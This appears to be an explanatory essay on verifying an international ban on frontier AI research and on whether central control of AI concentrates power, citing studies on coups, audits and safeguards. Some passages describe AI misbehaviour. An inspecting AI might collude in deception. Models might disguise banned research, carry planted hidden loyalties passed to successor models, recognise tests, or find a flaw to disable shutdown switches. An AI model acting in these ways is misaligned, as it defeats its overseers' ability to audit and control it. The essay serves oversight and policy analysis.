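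Declared organisations are easier to watch. Auditors could work inside the labs full-time, as inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could use AI to scan a lab's code for forbidden methods and see only its findings, which would protect trade secrets. Labs could register research plans in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials, and submit results for review before publishing them. They could also keep records for inspectors and have at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no banned work was going on. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying.

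Stricter measures include installing monitoring software on work computers and having researchers work in secure offices where phones are banned. Intelligence agencies do both, but many academics would hate it. Inspectors could also test a lab's models for improvements that its declared research did not explain. An unexplained jump would justify an investigation but would not prove cheating, since nobody can predict a model's abilities well. The remaining measures are monitoring chip design and chip factories, and teaching researchers the rules.

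The most valuable check on declared chips is to review the code of large training runs for new methods. A covert team might develop a method on a few hidden chips and then need a large, monitored data centre to benefit from it. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in the code would have evidence of forbidden research. They could also review training data, look for patterns of chip use typical of experiments, and scan what people ask AI models to do. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining in a similar way. Restricting chips to approved models is less promising, because the nearest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

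The last group of measures is meant to prevent the development of models that can do AI research, stop such models from spreading, and protect secret methods and data. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data. It would have been more useful a few years ago, before labs had models that could do much of their programming. The export controls on hacking software that a group of countries agreed to in 2013 are a precedent for restricting the spread of models.

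All five checks on chips fail if the chips are in a data centre nobody knows about. Scher considers this the most difficult problem.

### False alarms

Even an accurate monitoring system would flag many innocent people, because few researchers would break the rules. Suppose inspectors monitor 50,000 researchers, 50 of whom are doing banned work. If their system flags 90% of the offenders and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 45 offenders and about 500 innocent people.

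- It correctly flags 45 of the 50 offenders.
- It wrongly flags about 500 of the 49,950 innocent researchers.
- A flagged researcher is therefore guilty only about 8% of the time.

If the system ran every month and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag about 11% of innocent researchers (more than 5,000 people) at least once a year. A system that wrongly flagged 10% of innocent people would be nearly useless for deciding whom to punish, since fewer than 1% of those it flagged would be guilty.

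A second, equally accurate check on everyone flagged would leave about 40 offenders and five innocent people, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining suspects would be guilty. This holds only if the two checks make different mistakes. Another program that looked for the same unusual code would flag mostly the same people, whereas an inspector with records of chip use would have new evidence. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, and a court should require much more evidence before convicting anyone. Inspectors would also miss anyone who was not on their list.

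### When AI does the research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though people still set research priorities (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

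AI is still much better at some parts of research than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, even though the models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

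The small amount of hardware needed is more worrying for anyone trying to detect covert research. The system in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) edits the code for training a small language model, runs the experiment and learns from the result, all on a single chip. It outperformed human experts on its benchmark. In *Athanor* (2026), four AI agents with eight chips each worked on improving a small model after its initial training, without research advice from people. Both results show that automated research can be done with hardware that fits in a small room, though neither shows that AI can discover an advance as important as the transformer.

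Today a covert project needs skilled people as well as chips. Once AI can do all the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of a good enough model. Inspectors could no longer find it by looking for missing scientists, and few people would be left to inform on it. Some models that are useful for research may even run on home computers.

In declared data centres, however, AI systems doing research would be easier to monitor than human researchers. Inspectors could record everything a model wrote and every experiment it ran, with far fewer objections about privacy. AI could also read all this material, which would be too much for human inspectors. But a model might disguise its research as permitted work, and the AI doing the inspecting might make mistakes or even help with the deception. Even a low error rate would be a problem at high volume. If a data centre handled 10 million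 tasks a day and the inspecting program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

Automation therefore makes it easier to monitor companies that cooperate, but harder to find projects that don't cooperate. The longer governments wait before restricting research, the more they will have to rely on finding every significant group of chips.

### Earlier attempts to control science

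Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous knowledge before, and *Restricting dangerous research* reviews cases from cryptography, nuclear physics, chemistry and biology for lessons about AI.

At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. AI researchers have made no agreement as broad. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped publishing all its findings for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). But its decision could achieve little while other AI researchers kept posting their papers online for free.

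The record on biological weapons is much worse. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, allows work with dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on the reason for it. It also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An AI treaty that relied on declared intentions could fail in the same way, and a covert AI project could be far smaller.

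Nuclear secrecy began with physicists rather than governments. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard and others began in 1940 to withhold papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One paper reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons "born secret", meaning classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government.

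Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but no terrorist group is known to have built one. Secrecy may partly explain this, though the difficulty of getting bomb fuel probably explains more. Hidden chips would be AI's equivalent of hidden uranium, and they are much easier to buy.

Cryptography is a more discouraging precedent. Until 1996 the United States regulated exports of encryption software as weapons exports, and over the decades it has put secrecy orders on hundreds of patent applications in the field. Strong encryption spread anyway and now protects ordinary phones and bank websites. Like cryptography, AI research produces software that businesses badly want, and much of it is already public. The main difference is that anyone can run encryption on a laptop, while frontier AI still needs a data centre. As that difference shrinks, research restrictions will become less likely to work.

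### Free inquiry and privacy

Restricting research conflicts with the freedom to investigate and publish, which American law protects strongly. Mark and Scher think the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms researchers write and discuss, though not a model's weights. When the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules on encryption, a federal court agreed that software could be a form of speech, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

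A law that classified AI research would be especially hard to defend in court, because courts presume that stopping people from publishing is unconstitutional. The government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It persuaded a judge of this in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine wanted to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The government could cite hydrogen bomb tests as evidence of the danger in that case, but it has no comparable demonstration for superintelligence and would have to act before there was one.

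Mark and Scher still think a careful law could survive in court. Congress would have to pass it, since existing agencies lack the power, and it would need to explain why particular kinds of research meet the test. Licences for developing or releasing models would be easier to defend if the law had clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal to a court. Courts have often upheld rules that restrict what software does rather than the ideas it expresses, so a government could more easily defend a law that regulated experiments on large clusters and left papers and lectures alone. But leaving those unregulated would let dangerous ideas reach covert projects.

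Secrecy also stops outside scientists from finding mistakes in research they can't read, which is one reason the AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency. Some safety research depends on having more capable models to study, so a broad ban could delay the work that would make it safe to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues reply that they want to restrict as little as possible, and that a halt would give safety researchers more time. This is a good answer only if the regulator keeps approving safety research quickly, even when it might also improve a model's abilities.

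The privacy objection is just as serious. Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms to repress opponents, suppress legitimate research or steal secrets. A list of tens of thousands of scientists to interview and follow would help any government that wanted to intimidate them. Scher would design automated checks to reveal only evidence of violations, and people would look at the details only when necessary. A researcher's home country could supervise interviews by foreign officials. Governments could also begin with measures that intrude little, such as rewards for whistleblowers, and limit monitoring software to work computers at declared labs.

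Governments could reduce the need for surveillance by paying AI researchers to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Paying 5,000 leading AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, which is small compared with the cost of frontier data centres. The best-paid researchers might want more, and money would not stop someone who believed in building superintelligence, but inspectors would have fewer people to monitor.

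## Does central control remove the danger or move it?

A body that could find every large cluster of chips, inspect every lab and shut any of them down would be very powerful. It might stop the labs from gaining a decisive lead but gain one itself. How likely this is depends mostly on whether it only forbids advanced AI or also builds it.

### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how combining all Western work on AGI into one project would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

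A single project would end most racing between Western companies, though its own teams might still compete. The gain may be small, because regulation could also restrain racing without merging the companies, and competition has some good effects. Competing companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

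Central control could ease the race with China or make it worse. Pooling the West's chips might speed up American progress, and a bigger lead would let the United States slow down later, when AI is most dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model weights, or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. And American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find a pause politically hard, even with a comfortable lead.

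A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might start earlier. Larger projects have more employees and buildings that attackers could exploit, so a big enough one could be harder to protect than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would probably do more to protect the model weights from less skilled thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive to do so.

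A single project would more clearly concentrate power. No Western rival would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing in it. It would have little reason to sell its best AI cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A president could also work more closely with one project than with five. The project's designers could add checks, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But without rivals, the project wouldn't have to serve customers to survive, so it could later reverse any policy of doing so.

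For this reason Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralising, though they call the question very uncertain. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Their conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to seize power from everyone. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a single project cut the risk of an AI takeover by a quarter but added five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that both outcomes were equally bad. If the takeover risk started at 8%, centralising would reduce it by only two points, so the overall danger would grow. If it started at 40%, centralising would reduce it by ten points, which would outweigh the added risk of dictatorship. Eli Lifland's estimates imply a takeover risk of at least 50% under every plan he compared except Plan A. People who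 accept estimates like his have a much stronger reason to centralise, unless they also expect a single project to make the race with China worse.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of the premises behind this comparison look weaker two years later, especially the idea that separate companies are independent centres of power. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, citing national security but giving it no specific reasons. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) attributes the order to the Trump administration.

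A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying its "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Whoever was right, one government could take a leading lab's best products off the market without first explaining itself in public. That power is useful against a dangerous lab, but a president could also use it to restrict every lab except a favourite, giving that lab a decisive lead.

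Hadshar and Davidson also thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western projects. They may be right, but the United States still has no law requiring approval for a training run, and the White House accord is voluntary. If governments never pass such a law, the realistic alternative to a single project is several poorly regulated ones, which weakens the case against centralising.

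Their claim that China would speed up is harder to assess. They admitted they could be wrong if China lacked the chips to compete, and the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier, partly by copying.

The argument that rising costs would not force the labs to merge has held up well so far. It holds that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. At the end of 2025, five American labs still each had computing power equivalent to at least 600,000 H100 chips.

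### How a controller could abuse a monopoly

A coup normally needs many people. Soldiers have to obey the plotters, officials have to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe how advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation.

A president or general could replace human staff with AI that obeys only them, and would not have to persuade an army of robots that an illegal order was legal. This is a serious problem for a national project, because Aschenbrenner's main reason for trusting a government with superintelligence was that generals can refuse illegal orders.

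The leaders of an AI project could also give their AI a hidden loyalty. It would behave normally in tests and in daily use, then help them when an opportunity came. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every security check and later take part in a coup. If the AI helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and the leaders would have to corrupt only one generation themselves.

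Even AI with no special loyalty would be dangerous if only a few people could use it. They could have it plan strategy, write propaganda, break into computers and design weapons, while their opponents relied on much weaker models. At first they could use its advice to win political arguments and gather allies, without attacking anyone, until nobody could stop them.

A monopoly makes each of these easier. Outsiders would have less expertise for finding a hidden loyalty, and the project would have no commercial reason to let anyone else use its best model. If the government owned the project, its leaders would also be close to the people who command the army.

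If a government takes central control of AI, its leader might not end up in charge. Rulers have long feared the armies they need. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments could lose control through their AI systems, argues that AI would make a state stronger while making its leader dependent on the AI and its suppliers. A president who replaced unreliable generals with AI might be safe from the generals but at the mercy of whoever had trained the AI.

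The danger also doesn't require a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that modern democracies more often decline because elected leaders gradually expand their own powers. A leader with exclusive use of the best AI could do this faster, and there might be no clear moment when citizens or judges knew they had to resist.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, explains why even well-meaning controllers might change for the worse. The title refers to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts anyone who uses it, though Cotton-Barratt does not think AI is evil in this way. People behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour, and someone with enough power can ignore those rewards and punishments. Subordinates also hide bad news from powerful people, who gradually lose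 touch with what is happening. A project with great power would also attract people who want power.

Once the project had the power, its leaders would have a reason to keep it, because they could always give it away later but might never get it back. Each year, they could sincerely decide that it was too early to give it up.

Cotton-Barratt concedes that someone with absolute power would have no need to do terrible things to get more of it. A secure ruler might well be kinder than an insecure one. But other people would still depend on the ruler's goodwill and could do nothing if the ruler or a successor turned out badly.

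Cotton-Barratt thinks having three projects would help because they would compete to sell AI to everyone else, and if one behaved badly, the others could punish it. But they might also collude, and three is still a small number. The essay is deliberately one-sided but acknowledges that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on safety standards.

### Forbidding and building

Most of these dangers arise only if the controller has advanced AI. An authority that only enforces a ban needs inspectors, records of where the chips are, and enough force to close a data centre. It can do this with the same AI everyone else has, or without any.

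Under the 1946 plan for atomic energy, the authority would do dangerous research itself, because an agency that only policed others would fall behind them. This argument is weaker under a ban on advancing the frontier, because inspectors would have much less to keep up with. They would still need to understand new methods that researchers discovered by accident or in secret, but they could do so without training a frontier model.

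If the leaders of such an authority decided to seize power, they would first have to build the AI, which would mean taking over large data centres, expelling the other countries' inspectors and training new models, probably for months. This would give other governments a warning and some time to act. The leaders of a project that already had superintelligence would not need to take any of these steps.

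Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute behind the draft treaty, make the strongest case that a ban would not give governments too much power. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that one more ban would matter a great deal to the AI industry but be "a drop in the bucket" for governments. They also want the ban to apply to governments, so no state would get the technology that it denied to companies.

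This is a good answer to anyone who treats a ban and a government monopoly as equally dangerous. It is more convincing for limits on chips than for limits on research, because monitoring scientists reveals much more about citizens than counting chips does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that how intrusive the limits must be depends on when governments impose them. They think people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if progress continues, and they want governments to act before then.

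An authority that only forbids could still produce a decisive lead, mainly by enforcing its rules selectively. It could close every lab but one, or fail to inspect one government's military sites, leaving the favoured lab without competition. The draft treaty guards against this by sending American and Chinese inspectors to large training runs together, so favouring one lab would require both to ignore its violations. The treaty's looser rules for national security sites weaken that protection.

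A ban also has to end at some point, and the draft treaty suggests it might end with a single project. The authority that had enforced the ban would then be building AI itself, and it would have the best AI as well as the inspectors, chip records and enforcement powers. It would be safer to give those powers to a separate organisation before the project started.

### The risks of leaving it to competition

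Supporters of a central project to build AGI reply that a private company building it first may be worse, because the company's AI may simply obey the chief executive. Forethought argues that corporate boards were not designed to govern political power and have not been tested at it, and that even a company that obeyed its board would answer to its largest shareholders, who are a small fraction of society. Democracy is the best method people have tried for controlling political power.

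Competition that never produces a winner could also go badly. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. One of Assadi's examples is agriculture, which spread through competitive pressure without anyone choosing it. Companies might similarly hand more and more decisions to AI, each afraid that a rival would do it first. Assadi thinks an evolutionary future would be hard to prevent without a world government, strong coordination between countries, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack.

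That is a good argument against unrestrained competition, but it doesn't require a single AI project. Countries could coordinate by agreeing on limits that stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Distributing AI more widely does not remove the need for central enforcement either. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers the possibility that AGI will first emerge from a network of many specialised AI agents rather than from one model. Keeping such a network safe would still take some centralised enforcement, and powerful people or the network itself might capture the enforcement system and use it as a weapon.

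MacAskill's proposal for Forethought addresses this danger by sharing control between several democracies, which are unlikely to all become authoritarian. Each member would also insist on checks because it would fear the others. He also argues that since few democratic leaders want to be dictators, the median leader in a group is much less likely to want that than a leader picked at random.

If nine leaders had equal votes and each independently had a 20% chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that at least five did would be about 2%. But MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the votes, so the American president alone could decide any question that needs only a simple majority. The coalition would restrain its smaller members much better than its largest one, which is the member most likely to be able to take over.

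### Would the safeguards hold?

A safeguard that works against an ordinary government may fail against one with far superior AI. Under MacAskill's plan, for example, six of the nine founding countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of getting hold of each country's key, by hacking, bribery or threats, and that the attempts are independent:

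| Chance of getting any one key | Chance of getting at least six of nine | Chance of getting all nine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% | Less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 91% | 13% |

Divided keys protect very well against a weak attacker, but they are worse than a single key against an attacker with an 80% chance of getting any given key, because that attacker can fail three times and still get in.

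Switches that turn the data centres off work better if each country has its own and can use it without the others' agreement. An attacker must then disable all nine. Even with an 80% chance of disabling each one, the attacker would succeed only 13% of the time if the attempts were independent. They wouldn't really be independent, though. If all nine switches ran the same software, an AI that found one flaw could disable them together, so the countries should build theirs separately. The drawback of separate switches is that any one country could shut the project down for selfish reasons.

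Having many keys and switches can also give a false sense of security. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. For example, there might be three ways to stop a rogue project, each needing two institutions to cooperate: the grid operator and the army could cut its power, the foreign key-holders and the project's engineers could lock the weights, or the courts and the army could arrest its leaders. Five institutions share the power to stop the project, but anyone who controls the army and the engineers can block all three routes, and one person may control both if AI does their work.

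Time limits depend even more on the holder's goodwill. MacAskill's deadline for replacing the interim rules can fall up to five years after AGI, when a project with superintelligence could ignore it. Communist parties also described their dictatorships as temporary. A deadline would be more reliable if it took physical effect before the project had overwhelming power. For example, the project's chips might stop working unless other countries kept renewing their permission, as in Plan A. A strong enough AI might find a way round that, but the attempt could alert the other countries while they still had some way to respond.

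Outside auditors face a different problem, because the AI they have to judge may be cleverer than they are. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only question a model seldom found the hidden loyalties that researchers had planted in it, while checks on the training data were much more reliable. Auditors therefore need to see how the project trains its AI. They also need to start early, because a clean result is much weaker evidence once a model can recognise a test and influence its successors.

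The value of an audit also depends on who employs the auditors. *AI Integrity* (2026) judged that attacks planting hidden loyalties in AI were unlikely at the time but plausible in the near future, as AI becomes essential to weapons. It recommends that the US government hire dedicated staff and learn to evaluate models itself for ideological bias, which is a simpler problem. Government testers could also look for hidden loyalties in AI that the government buys from a company. In a national project, though, they would be testing for loyalty to their own leaders, so Congress, the courts or allied countries would need their own testers.

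The right to leave a coalition project is only a right to protest unless the departing country can take something with it. A country that kept a copy of the weights and the chips on its soil could still defend itself, but every such departure would create another project and might restart the race. A ban needs the opposite rule, so the draft treaty makes a country give up its large chip clusters before it leaves. Governments that moved from a ban to a joint project would have to rewrite this rule, ideally before the project trained anything powerful.

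The safeguards most likely to survive are those that keep everyone else's AI from falling too far behind. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading project sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. At past rates of progress, the buyers would be about 8 to 12 months behind. Today's leading labs are already closer together than that, so the rule would affect them little. If progress became ten times faster, the buyers would be only about a month behind, so the rule would allow a shorter lead just when a lead becomes more dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson think that such measures, combined with outside oversight and cheap public access to nearly the best models, could make the risk of a decisive lead very low, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

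The rule could fail if the leader hid its best model, or if a tenfold advantage was enough to win. Buyers would also need enough chips to run what they bought.

A central project could follow a similar rule by doing only the initial training and safety tests, then letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Cotton-Barratt worries that this would still leave a single point of control, since the companies would depend on the project to keep renewing their access. They would be much safer from losing access if they had their own copies of the weights, on chips the project could not switch off. But each extra copy would make the weights easier to steal, and better security was one of the main reasons for having a single project.
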